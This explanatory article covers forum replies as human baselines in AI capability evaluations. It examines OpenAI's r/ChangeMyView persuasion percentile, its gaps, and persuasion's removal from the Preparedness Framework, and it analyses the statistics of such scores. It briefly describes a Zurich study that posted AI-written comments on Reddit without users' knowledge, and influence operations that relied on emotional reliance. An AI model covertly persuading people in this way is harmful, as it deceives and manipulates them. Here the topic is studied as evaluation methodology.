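# Online forum replies as human baselines in AI capability evaluations

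## What is a human baseline, and why take one from a forum?

A human baseline is people's performance on a task, which evaluators compare with an AI model's performance on the same task. Both are usually expressed as a number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. Evaluators often recruit people to do the task, but sometimes they collect replies that people have already posted on a forum such as Reddit, have a model answer the same posts, and compare the two sets of answers. They may then publish the result as a percentile, meaning the share of some human group that the model outscored.

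A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items). That figure alone doesn't show how much danger the model poses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives a similar example in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A score of 10% could be strong or poor, and comparing it with human performance is one way to find out which.

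Baselines also serve as thresholds for adding safeguards. Some developers have promised extra safeguards once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and McCaslin and colleagues note that many in the field treat expert-level performance as the mark of high competence. If the experts had too little time or no reason to try, the baseline is too low, so the model passes it early and its risk looks larger than it is.

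A claim that a model is "superhuman" should rest on a human baseline, but many benchmarks don't include one. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about pictures, and found that 52 gave no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general and found that 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline.

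### People, task and conditions

Every human baseline depends on who did the task, what the task was and under what conditions they did it, whether or not the evaluators report these details. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test built from short problems that most people can solve, reports all three. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions, and none of the four had written or reviewed the question. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, without web search, calculators, code or AI models, and got 80.3% of the answers right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. This change to the task alone raised the human score to 90.8% on the remaining 136 questions.

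"Human" can refer to very different groups. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then scoring an AI system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, sets a much higher standard. It recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford, and it compares AI systems with the best human attempt at each task. A model could outperform 99% of the first group on a task and still always do worse than the best specialist attempt.

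How people are tested can affect a human baseline as much as who they are. Kang and colleagues had 100 online participants answer questions drawn from a set of 960, under four viewing conditions. In the hardest, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Human accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest. Of the 20 models that took the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second, with the same model answers used in both comparisons. Only one of the 101 reports in the team's audit mentioned a time limit for its human participants.

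The conditions of a baseline also include the tools people may use. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task, and the rules let them use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline is a person plus a model. *Humanity's First Exam* prohibited even copying and pasting.

All of this bears on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that suit arithmetic by hand. A model's high score on AIME problems is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

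The human half of a comparison can go wrong in the same way. For V*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants chose between two options, so guessing would have earned 50%, and they averaged at most 60.6% in any condition. The researchers suspect that people could not make out the details on a fixed-size screen. If they are right, a model that beat those participants would have done so mostly because their pictures were too small.

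### How a forum thread works

Reddit is a collection of communities called subreddits, each with its own topic and a name that begins with "r/". A user, called the original poster, starts a thread by submitting a question or an opinion. Anyone with a Reddit account can then comment or vote, as *I understand your perspective* (2026) describes. A direct reply to the original post is called a top-level reply. Replies to other replies branch off beneath them, forming a tree.

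Paid administrators run Reddit as a whole, but volunteer moderators govern each subreddit with wide latitude. They set the rules, remove posts and ban users, according to *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026). Their rules shape the text that a researcher finds. *MoMoE* (2025), a study of AI-assisted moderation, lists examples: r/AskHistorians forbids speculation and anecdote, r/science forbids medical advice, and r/ChangeMyView requires every top-level reply to challenge the original poster.

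That last forum, started in 2013, is the most important for tests of persuasion. The original poster states an opinion, other users try to change it, and the poster can award a delta (Δ) to a comment that succeeds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the draft abstract of a University of Zurich experiment on the forum, reproduces a condensed thread in which a user argued that teachers of subjects in high demand should earn more. In a top-level reply, one user warned that the English teacher would come to resent the physics teacher, and the poster thanked them and awarded a delta. Another reply criticized the market thinking behind the proposal. The poster argued back, but awarded a second delta to a comment further down that branch that suggested higher pay for all teachers.

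When a text changes people's minds, they rarely say so publicly beside it. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, chose the forum because its users do so and because their arguments resemble everyday ones on social media. The signal is coarse, though. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes full reversals from revisions and from concessions of a good point, and notes that a yes-or-no mark from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

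Some subreddits also check writers' credentials. On r/AskDocs, where people ask medical questions, a user can send professional credentials to the moderators and receive a "Physician" tag. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) collected 50 replies with the tag. They relied on the moderators to verify credentials and could not learn the writers' specialties or experience.

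### The case for forum replies

A forum baseline is a human baseline made of replies that people posted online for their own reasons and evaluators later collected. The alternative is a recruited baseline, which comes from people the evaluators asked, and usually paid, to do the evaluation task.

The most obvious difference between recruited participants and forum replies is price. For *TasteVal*, the researchers paid each of their 24 experts to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading up on the field before the task began. Forum replies already exist in large numbers. *Change My View?* analyses a slice of r/ChangeMyView that holds 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments by 34,911 people. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) gathered 132,728 posts from a single month of r/AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. Two or four people per task give an evaluator a rough average, but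 calculating a percentile requires a whole distribution of human performance, which a forum supplies almost for free.

Forum questions also come from real problems. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the test. Someone who posts on r/AskDocs generally has a symptom and wants to know about it. Their post has the vague wording, missing details and worry that a test designer would have to invent.

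People who argued on Reddit in 2014 were not writing for an AI evaluation, whereas many persuasion studies have relied on crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. *Can AI Change Your View?* argues that crowd workers know they are being observed, which may bias their behavior, and that controlled settings miss much of how people change their minds in ordinary life. This criticism seems right, if incomplete. Paid participants may try to please the researcher, or may not try at all. Kang and colleagues had to exclude one of 34 recruits from a follow-up study for clicking straight through.

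Still, the complaint supports less than it may seem to. The Zurich abstract cites other work for these biases and reports no measurement of their size. It also makes the case for the team's own field experiment, in which the team posted AI-generated comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. Forum writers who don't know they are being tested can still have other reasons to behave unnaturally. They write for an audience and collect votes, and on r/ChangeMyView a running count of deltas appears beside a user's name.

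An evaluator who uses forum replies gives up control over the people and the conditions. McCaslin and colleagues ask that any report with a human baseline state how many people took part, what qualified them, how the evaluators found them, how much time and which tools they had, and what they stood to gain from doing well. For a forum reply, most of that information was never recorded. The evaluator can't tell, for example, whether the writer spent two minutes on it or an hour. Even the task is uncertain, since a person who replies to a post may want to help, to argue, or to get a laugh.

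### Rival, reference or norm

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the replies are used. In the best-known evaluations, they are the standard the model is meant to beat. OpenAI compared its models with human replies from r/ChangeMyView, and Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with physicians on r/AskDocs. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* later replicated the r/AskDocs comparison with a large sample of online participants.

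Other researchers treat forum replies as reference answers for a model to resemble. Krishnappa and colleagues sampled 15,000 r/AskReddit questions from September 2025 and had five small open models answer each in under 50 words. They automatically scored each answer's similarity to all the top-level replies to its question. As a control, they scored the same replies against the model's answer to a different question. One measure, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, clearly separated the true pairs from the mismatched ones but gave the five models almost identical scores. Another seemed to rank the models, but most of the difference vanished when the researchers accounted for answer length. The similarity scores were therefore close to useless for choosing a model. The researchers also caution that the replies are not ground truth, since a popular opinion can be wrong.

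Forum replies can also represent a norm, the shared judgment of a community, which a model may match or depart from. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 r/relationship_advice posts with the highest-voted top-level reply to each, excluding very short or unpopular replies. It then looked closely at 153 threads, many about abuse or threats to safety, in which at least 70% of the eligible human replies leaned towards leaving the partner. In these threads, the models recommended leaving at roughly half the human rate. This could mean that the models are too cautious or that the forum is too quick to recommend leaving. Van Nuenen treats the community as a fixed reference point and explicitly not as a gold standard, because votes on that subreddit favour blunt and certain advice. The top reply is therefore probably more extreme than what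 a friend would say.

In both studies a careless or mistaken reply is still good evidence, because it is part of what the community says. When a model is scored against the replies, however, careless ones lower the baseline and make the model look more capable. Cornelisse and colleagues had four doctors rate their 50 physician-tagged replies alongside 100 AI answers to the same questions. They could have used the ratings to compare AI with physicians, but they presented the replies as examples of what the public can find online rather than as a benchmark of how well physicians perform.

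## How did OpenAI turn Reddit replies into a percentile?

The ChangeMyView test first appeared in September 2024 in OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a model, and this one covered o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI (2024) reported the test again that December for the full o1 model, and OpenAI (2025) did so in January for o3-mini. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported it a fourth time in February, for an agent that browses the web and writes long reports. All four cards describe the method in nearly the same way.

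### From a post about shoes to a score

OpenAI first collected posts from r/ChangeMyView. All four cards give the same example, in which a user argues that visitors to a home should take their shoes off by default because it is polite, shoes carry dirt and germs, and hosts feel uncomfortable having to ask. OpenAI also collected replies people had already written on the forum, which became the human baseline. It then prompted its models to write replies that would persuade the original poster.

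Raters saw the original post with either a human or an AI reply, and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5 using a custom rubric. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these evaluations and compared the scores of the human and AI replies.

The published figure is the chance that a randomly selected model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly selected human reply, called the probability of superiority. OpenAI wrote that readers could roughly interpret it as the model's percentile among humans. Leaving ties aside, a score of 50% means the model's replies are rated higher than human replies as often as they are rated lower.

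The test measures how persuasive a reply looks to a third party. The original poster, who wrote about shoes, never read the model's reply and so could not award it a delta. A rater can give an argument a 5 even if it doesn't change their own view of shoes.

### The scores

In September 2024, OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini at roughly the 70th to 80th percentile of humans. It raised the range to the 80th to 90th percentile in the three later cards. In all four cards, OpenAI reported that no model performed far better than humans, by which it meant scoring above the 95th percentile. The first three cards also call that level "clear superhuman performance".

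The September card has a chart with exact values. The individual figures for the later rounds come from an Ars Technica article, *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. The 82 in its headline is the score of a near-final version of o3-mini.

| Model | Percentile | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | September 2024 card |
| GPT-3.5 | 38 | Ars Technica |
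| o1-mini | 69.5 | September 2024 card |
| o1-mini | 77 | Ars Technica |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | September 2024 card |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | September 2024 card |
| o1 | high 80s | Ars Technica |
| o3-mini | 82 | Ars Technica |
| Deep research | 80 to 90 | February 2025 card |

Two models appear twice, with different scores. GPT-3.5 was level with the human replies in the September chart, but lost about three in five comparisons in the figures Ars Technica reported. The score for o1-mini rose by more than seven points, but stayed below the 80 to 90 range where OpenAI had placed it in December.

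OpenAI warned in the December card that some results might differ slightly from September's because it had tested a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview instead of a near-final one. Neither reason applies to GPT-3.5 or o1-mini. A weaker or stronger set of human replies would have moved both scores in the same direction, so a simple change in the difficulty of the baseline doesn't explain the shift either. If each model received at least a few hundred of the 3,000 ratings, chance alone would probably not produce a 12-point drop. Different raters, a revised rubric or a different mix of posts could have caused the shift.

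Differences of a few points between models therefore deserve little weight. In the September chart, the released version of o1-preview scored 81.8, about six points above a research version without the final safety training, which scored 75.7. The gap between o3-mini and o1 in the later figures is about as large.

The scores also stopped rising after o1, perhaps because the models had stopped getting more persuasive. But the five-point scale may be partly responsible, because no model can outscore a human reply that received a 5.

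### What the cards leave out

The cards don't include the rubric, so a reader can't tell whether a 5 was for sound reasoning, good prose or changing the rater's mind. They also don't say how many raters took part, how OpenAI found them, or whether they could guess which replies came from a model. They don't give the lengths of the replies or the dates of the threads, and the dates would help show whether the models had read the threads in training. OpenAI noted whether the questions had leaked for several other tests in the deep research card, but not for this one. The cards also don't include any replies, human or AI, to the post about shoes.

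OpenAI gave fuller details in the same documents for another test, which compared answers to questions about biological threats. It reported that 46 biology experts judged the answers. Each human answer came from the three top-scoring responses by experts who had internet access, and OpenAI formatted the answers to control for differences in style. Readers can therefore tell that o1 was compared with strong human answers, but they have no such information about the human replies in the ChangeMyView test.

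In September, OpenAI offered one argument that the test was robust. In a second test, people saw two short political messages by different models and picked the more persuasive one. The models ranked in a very similar order in both tests. This is some evidence that the ChangeMyView test can rank models, but it can't support the percentile because the second test included no messages by human writers.

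The most important gap in OpenAI's description is how it chose the human replies. The list of steps describes the baseline as "existing persuasive human responses", but the definition of the score compares the model with "a randomly selected human response". The same score would indicate a more persuasive model if the human replies were chosen for being persuasive than if they were chosen at random.

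Suppose 100 people reply to the post about shoes and ten of them earn a delta. If a model's reply is rated higher than 82 of the 100, it is at the 82nd percentile of all replies. But the 18 replies it failed to beat could include all ten delta winners, in which case it beat none of the arguments that had worked. If OpenAI kept only delta winners and the model beat 82% of those, it would have outscored about four in five arguments that had changed someone's mind, which is a much stronger result.

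The two phrases are compatible if OpenAI first selected persuasive replies and then drew from them at random, which is probably the most natural reading of the steps. But the comparison group would then be persuasive replies, and "percentile relative to humans" would describe the score poorly. It would also be unclear what counted as persuasive. OpenAI might have looked for deltas or upvotes, relied on its staff's judgment, or meant any reply that tried to persuade.

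The Ars Technica headline referred to "Reddit users" instead of replies. One user can write hundreds of replies and another none, so the share of replies can't be read as a share of users.

### What depended on the number

The test helped OpenAI decide whether it could release a model. Under its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including persuasion. The company could deploy a model only if its rating, with safeguards in place, was Medium or below.

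OpenAI defined the persuasion levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost. Low meant a low-quality article. Medium meant typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly assigned person. High meant the effectiveness of "a country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

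OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini and deep research Medium for persuasion. The percentile alone did not determine this rating. According to the o3-mini system card, OpenAI staff mapped the results of "indicator" tests to possible risk levels, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then chose the rating. The persuasion tests also included two automated games, in which the model tried to talk GPT-4o into donating money or saying a secret word. Only the ChangeMyView procedure compared a model's writing with a person's, so any claim about how the models compared with human writers had to rely on that test.

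OpenAI made two such claims in the summaries of the first three cards. One was that the models did not outperform top human writers. This may well have been true, but the ChangeMyView results in the cards can't show it, because OpenAI did not identify any top writers in the baseline. A model that beats 85% of the human replies might lose to every excellent writer in the baseline or beat most of them, and the baseline might not include any. To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare the model with the best writers separately, as it had once compared GPT-4o with professional writers.

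The other claim was that the models' arguments were "similarly persuasive" to human-written text on the same topics. Similar persuasiveness would give a score near 50, which fits badly with OpenAI's own account that an o1 reply had an 80 to 90% chance of beating a human one. If the human replies were typical of human writing, o1 was well above typical, and it was further above if they were unusually good. If they were unusually bad, the test could not show how o1 compared with typical human writing.

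Medium may still have been the right rating. The framework had no level between Medium, which meant about as persuasive as an ordinary op-ed, and High, which meant able to sway a whole country. A model could therefore be much more persuasive than the average Reddit user and still fall far short of High. But the ChangeMyView test was poorly suited to detecting High, and no card gives a score that would have indicated it. The 95th percentile marked "superhuman" performance, but in the framework OpenAI had used that word for Critical, the power to make almost anyone act against their own interest, and a model could outscore 95% of forum replies without coming close to that.

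OpenAI originally imagined different tests. The mock scorecard in its 2023 framework gives invented examples of evidence that might support a rating. In one, researchers would check whether political articles by a model changed readers' beliefs more than articles by people. In others, they would count donations, browser extension installations, or employees who gave up their login details to a phishing email. These tests measure what people believe or do after reading, whereas the ChangeMyView raters only gave an opinion of the text.

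OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for o3-mini and related models, citing Medium ratings in persuasion and two other categories, and trained the models to refuse some political persuasion tasks. The released o1 had already refused the test with political messages, so OpenAI could not score it on that test. The models did not refuse the ChangeMyView task.

### How persuasion left the framework

The deep research card of 25 February 2025 still reports a score between 80 and 90, but it omits the earlier line about top human writers, and OpenAI no longer justified the Medium rating by comparing the model with them. It argued instead that deep research was slow, expensive to run and subject to tight usage limits. Anyone planning a mass persuasion campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

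OpenAI also wrote that it was reconsidering its whole approach. It now argued that real-world persuasion risk depends not only on the ability to write persuasive content, but also on how someone personalizes it, distributes it at scale and presents it to people over time. The influence operations it had detected on its own platform often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance. A test in which a rater reads one reply to one post doesn't measure any of these factors.

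The next card, for GPT-4.5, does not include the ChangeMyView test. OpenAI repeated that it was reconsidering its approach and again gave a rating of Medium, this time based on the two automated games. GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to donate in 57% of conversations and to say the secret word in 72%. No person wrote, read or judged any of the persuasion, so the rating no longer had a human baseline.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria but did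 not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would handle the rest through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The definition of severe harm can't explain the change by itself, because OpenAI used a very similar definition in 2023, with the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, and counted persuasion as a category under it. The additional criteria are new, and persuasion looks weakest on measurability. In the new framework, OpenAI also dropped the "low" level and the "medium" level, which persuasion had received in every one of these cards, saying that the two levels had played no operational part in the work.

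*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports several critics' objections to the downgrade. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

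*Goldman and Kahn* also spoke to an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who defended the decision anonymously. The researcher thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is vaguer than that of a biological or cyber attack and hard to evaluate before release.

The ChangeMyView test supports the point about evaluation. OpenAI spent months reporting a number whose baseline it never fully described, and it came to doubt how that number related to real influence. But the difficulty of measuring persuasion is a reason to look for a better test, and OpenAI's new framework included "Research Categories" for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks there, along with several kinds of autonomous behavior, but not persuasion. The closest entry was long-range autonomy,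 which mentioned social engineering.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It accepts that society, or other teams at OpenAI, could deal with Medium persuasion. Its concern is with the two levels above Medium, because society could not cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. It argues that a company should therefore track the capability long before it arrives. This seems right, but a percentile of forum replies would have given little warning.

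Later evidence supports Etzioni's concern about the trend. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a 2026 study in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans who had practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. OpenAI had still not returned persuasion to its rated categories by 9 July 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

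## What does "82nd percentile of humans" mean here?

The near-final o3-mini's score of 82 is a probability of superiority, which compares one model reply with one human reply at a time. OpenAI roughly reads this as a percentile, which is correct only if "percentile" means the average rank of the model's replies among the human replies. That average can differ a good deal from the rank of a typical model reply. It also ranks replies rather than people, so the score doesn't mean that the model argues better than 82% of people.

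Heights show why the average and the typical can differ. *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, a 2015 teaching note by Karl Wuensch, gives average heights for young adults of 69.7 inches for men and 64.3 for women, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 2.8 and 2.6 inches. If heights in both groups follow a bell curve, a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. A man of average height is taller than about 98% of women. The 92% is lower because a random man is sometimes short.

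### An average of ranks

The same thing happens with ratings from 1 to 5. The shares in this table are invented.

| Rating | Human replies | Model replies | Percentile rank among human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 5% | 35 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 65 |
| 4 | 15% | 45% | 87.5 |
| 5 | 5% | 25% | 97.5 |

The percentile rank in the last column is the share of human replies with a lower rating, plus half the share with the same rating. A model reply rated 4 beats the 80% of human replies rated 3 or lower and ties with another 15%, so its rank is 87.5. Averaging the ranks over all the model's replies gives 0.05 × 35 + 0.25 × 65 + 0.45 × 87.5 + 0.25 × 97.5 = 81.75, or about 82.

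Counting pairs gives the same answer. The model's reply is rated higher in 73.25% of all possible pairs and the same in 17%. Adding half the ties to the wins gives 81.75%.

This is no coincidence. The rank of any one model reply is its chance of beating a randomly chosen human reply, with a tie counting as half a win. Averaging that chance over the model's replies gives the chance for a randomly chosen one. If M is the rating of a random model reply, H the rating of a random human reply, and F(m) the percentile rank of a rating m among the human replies, written as a fraction, then:

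P(M > H) + ½ P(M = H) = the average of F(M)

Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, use this identity to estimate the probability from data. They call the ranks "placements" because each gives the place a member of one group would take in the other.

The median model reply in the table scored 4, which puts it at the 87.5th percentile, above the average of 82. The average is lower because 30% of the model's replies scored only 2 or 3.

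### Where the typical reply sits

OpenAI did not publish the shares of replies that got each rating, so working back from 82 to the typical reply takes an assumption. The usual one is that quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in both groups. Let Δ be the gap between the two averages, and let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the human and model replies. The difference between a random model reply and a random human reply then also follows a bell curve, with average Δ and variance σₕ² + σₘ². The chance that this difference is above zero is:

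P = Φ(Δ / √(σₕ² + σₘ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Since Φ(0.915) is 0.82, a score of 82% means that the gap is 0.915 times the square root in the formula. If the two groups are equally spread out, that root is 1.41 standard deviations, so the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations. The median model reply is then that far above the human average and beats Φ(1.3), or 90%, of human replies. RDocumentation's *Convert Standardized Mean Difference to Common Language Effect Sizes*, a manual page for statistical software, gives formulas for both percentages and calls the second one Cohen's U₃.

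| Score (probability of superiority) | Gap in standard deviations | Percentile rank of the median model reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 77.1 |
| 82% | 1.29 | 90.2 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 96.5 |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99.0 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 99.95 |

OpenAI would have called a model superhuman if it scored above the 95th percentile. To reach that score, a model's typical reply would therefore have to beat about 99 in 100 human replies. A model whose typical reply beat 95 in 100 would score only 88%. Ars Technica put o1 in the high 80s, so on these assumptions o1's typical reply may already have beaten about 95 in 100 human replies.

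This result depends on the assumption that model and human replies vary equally. A score of 82% puts the median model reply at the 85th percentile if the model's replies vary half as much as the human ones, and at the 98th if they vary twice as much. One model's replies to one kind of prompt probably vary less than those of a crowd of strangers, so the best guess seems to be between the 82nd and 90th percentile.

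### Replies are not people

A ranking of people would need an average rating for each person. These averages vary less than the ratings of single replies, because everyone writes some better and some worse replies. Suppose that the model's ratings are spread as widely as the human ratings, and that half the variance in the human ratings comes from differences between writers and half from variation within each writer's replies. A model that scores 82% would then have a higher average than about 97% of the writers. If each writer always wrote equally well, the figure would be 90%. A reader can't tell from the score alone which figure is closer, even if every user had written the same number of replies.

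Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did compare the AI with individual people. They estimated each human persuader's average effect on conversation partners' opinions over a series of text conversations. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, because they tested some people both before and after coaching. None was higher than the estimate for AI. This comes much closer to what "percentile of humans" suggests, although it covers only people the researchers recruited.

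### What happens to ties

On a five-point scale many pairs tie, and the system cards don't state how OpenAI counted ties. In the invented table, counting each tie as half a win gives 82%. Counting only outright wins gives 73%. Leaving ties out gives 88%, since 83 of every 100 pairs have a winner and the model wins 73.25 of them. These three scores come from the same ratings, but they differ by more than the scores of most models in OpenAI's results do.

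OpenAI defined the score as the chance that the model's reply "is rated as more persuasive", which, read literally, counts only outright wins. On that reading, two equally persuasive groups would each score below 50%. If both had the human ratings in the table, they would tie in 24.5% of pairs and each would win about 38%. GPT-3.5's score of 50.2 in September 2024 would then mean that it was ahead of the human replies, and the later 38 that Ars Technica reported could mean that it was level with them. The drop is hard to explain by a change in how OpenAI counted ties, because a switch to outright wins would also have lowered o1-mini's score, which rose.

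Leaving ties out is the riskiest choice, because it hides how often raters saw no difference. *Inference for the Mann-Whitney Effect for Right-Censored and Tied Data* (2016) quotes Wang and Pocock's warning that a related measure, the win ratio, should be used only when ties are negligible, but 17% of pairs tie in the invented example.

Evaluators can also avoid the problem by forbidding ties. In *I understand your perspective*, researchers showed people two comments on the same post and made them pick the one more likely to change the poster's mind. This gives a percentage with no ties to account for, but people who see no difference have to guess, which pushes the result towards 50%. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) instead let people rate two debate excerpts as equally persuasive.

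### Noisy raters pull the score towards 50%

A reply that gets a 4 from one rater might get a 2 from another. This kind of random error spreads out the ratings in both groups without changing the gap between their averages, so it moves the score closer to 50%.

Suppose a model would score 82% with perfect raters, but real raters add random error as large as the true spread among the replies. The variance of each group doubles, so the 0.915 inside Φ shrinks to 0.647 and the score drops to 74%, which underestimates the model.

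Test designers describe this with reliability, written R, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. In the example R is 0.5. Baker (2026) shows in *Psychometric Tests* that someone whose true ability is z standard deviations above average would rank at Φ(z) on a perfect test, but lands on average at Φ(z√R) on a real one. In the example, someone whose true ability is at the 82nd percentile therefore lands at the 74th on average. Baker also gives the chance that the better of two people gets the higher score, which is 75% at the same reliability.

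Noise causes even more error at the extremes. Baker calculates that a test needs a reliability of at least about 0.9 to identify four in five of the people who are truly in the top few percent. An evaluator who wants to compare a model with the best human replies on a forum could not identify those replies from one careless rating each.

Raters disagree a lot about persuasiveness. Robinson and colleagues had seven crowd workers judge each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts from political debates between students and language models. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.151 for ratings from 0 to 10 of how persuasive an image was for a given message. The alpha rose to 0.5 only after the researchers converted the ratings to yes-or-no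 votes and discarded every image-message pair on which fewer than 75% of the votes agreed.

Robinson and colleagues argue that the disagreement in their study reflects real differences in taste more than error, and they found that the overall ranking of the debaters was still stable. They may be right, but this makes little difference to a score built from single ratings, because a rater with unusual taste shifts a rating just as a careless one does. The stable ranking does suggest that noisy raters can put models in the right order even if the models' percentages are inaccurate.

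Disagreement isn't inevitable, though. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), three people judged which of two texts used more persuasive language and by how much, with an alpha of 0.61. Their question was easier, since a reader can spot persuasive language without guessing whether it would work on anyone. They also compared two texts, so a harsh rater and a generous one could still agree. OpenAI's raters graded each reply from 1 to 5, so differences in strictness can affect the score.

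OpenAI did not publish a figure for agreement between its raters. If their ratings had a reliability of only 0.15, roughly what the image study's alpha suggests, a true win rate of 82% would have appeared as 64%. To score 82% with such raters, the model would have had to win 99% of comparisons judged by perfect raters. That seems too high for o3-mini, so OpenAI's raters were probably more consistent, perhaps because of the rubric.

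This error is a problem for a safety test because the evaluator would recognize a superhuman model later than they should. If the noise is as large as the true spread, a model would need a true score of 99% to reach the 95% line.

Differences between posts could also have moved the score towards 50%. OpenAI's definition compares a random model reply with a random human reply, but doesn't specify that both answer the same post. Some opinions are much easier to argue against than others, so if OpenAI mixed replies to different posts, a weak reply to an easy post could outscore a good reply to a hard one.

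### One human reply or the best of ten

An original poster on r/ChangeMyView often gets many replies and needs only one good one, so it matters whether the model can beat the best human reply in a thread. A score of 82% against a single random reply makes the model look better at this than it is.

A model reply at percentile rank p among human replies beats one random human reply with probability p, and beats all of ten random human replies with probability p¹⁰. A reply at the 90th percentile therefore beats all ten 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one at the 99th does so 90% of the time. In the normal example with equal spreads, a model that beats a single human reply 82% of the time, averaged over all the model's replies, beats the best of three 64% of the time and the best of ten about 42% of the time.

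Multiplying 0.82 by itself ten times gives a 14% chance of winning all ten comparisons. This estimate is too low because it treats the comparisons as independent, when the same model reply takes part in all of them. A strong reply tends to win all ten, while a weak one may lose several.

The 42% is still impressive. If an eleventh person from the same forum had replied instead of the model, their reply would have been the best of the eleven only 9% of the time. But it also means that in most threads with ten human replies, at least one would be better than the model's.

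The right comparison depends on the risk being evaluated. Single replies are a suitable baseline for testing whether AI could replace the average paid commenter in an influence campaign. If the concern is that a model could change minds that a whole thread of people could not, the best human reply is a better baseline. The human comments in *I understand your perspective* had all won a delta, so they were closer to the best reply in a thread than to a randomly chosen one.

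### Scores bunch up near the top

As a model gets better, each further improvement of the same size adds less to its score. In the normal example with equal spreads, a model at 82% that improves by about one standard deviation rises to 95%. Another standard deviation takes it to 99%, and a third adds less than one point. The IQ examples in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* show the same flattening. Widening the gap between two groups from 0 to 10 IQ points raises the probability from 50% to 68%, but going from 40 to 50 points raises it only from 97% to 99%.

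A two-point difference is therefore minor in the middle of the range but may be large near the top, where it is also harder to measure. At 99%, the score depends on the one comparison in a hundred that the model loses, and those losses may come from a few excellent human replies or a few mistaken ratings.

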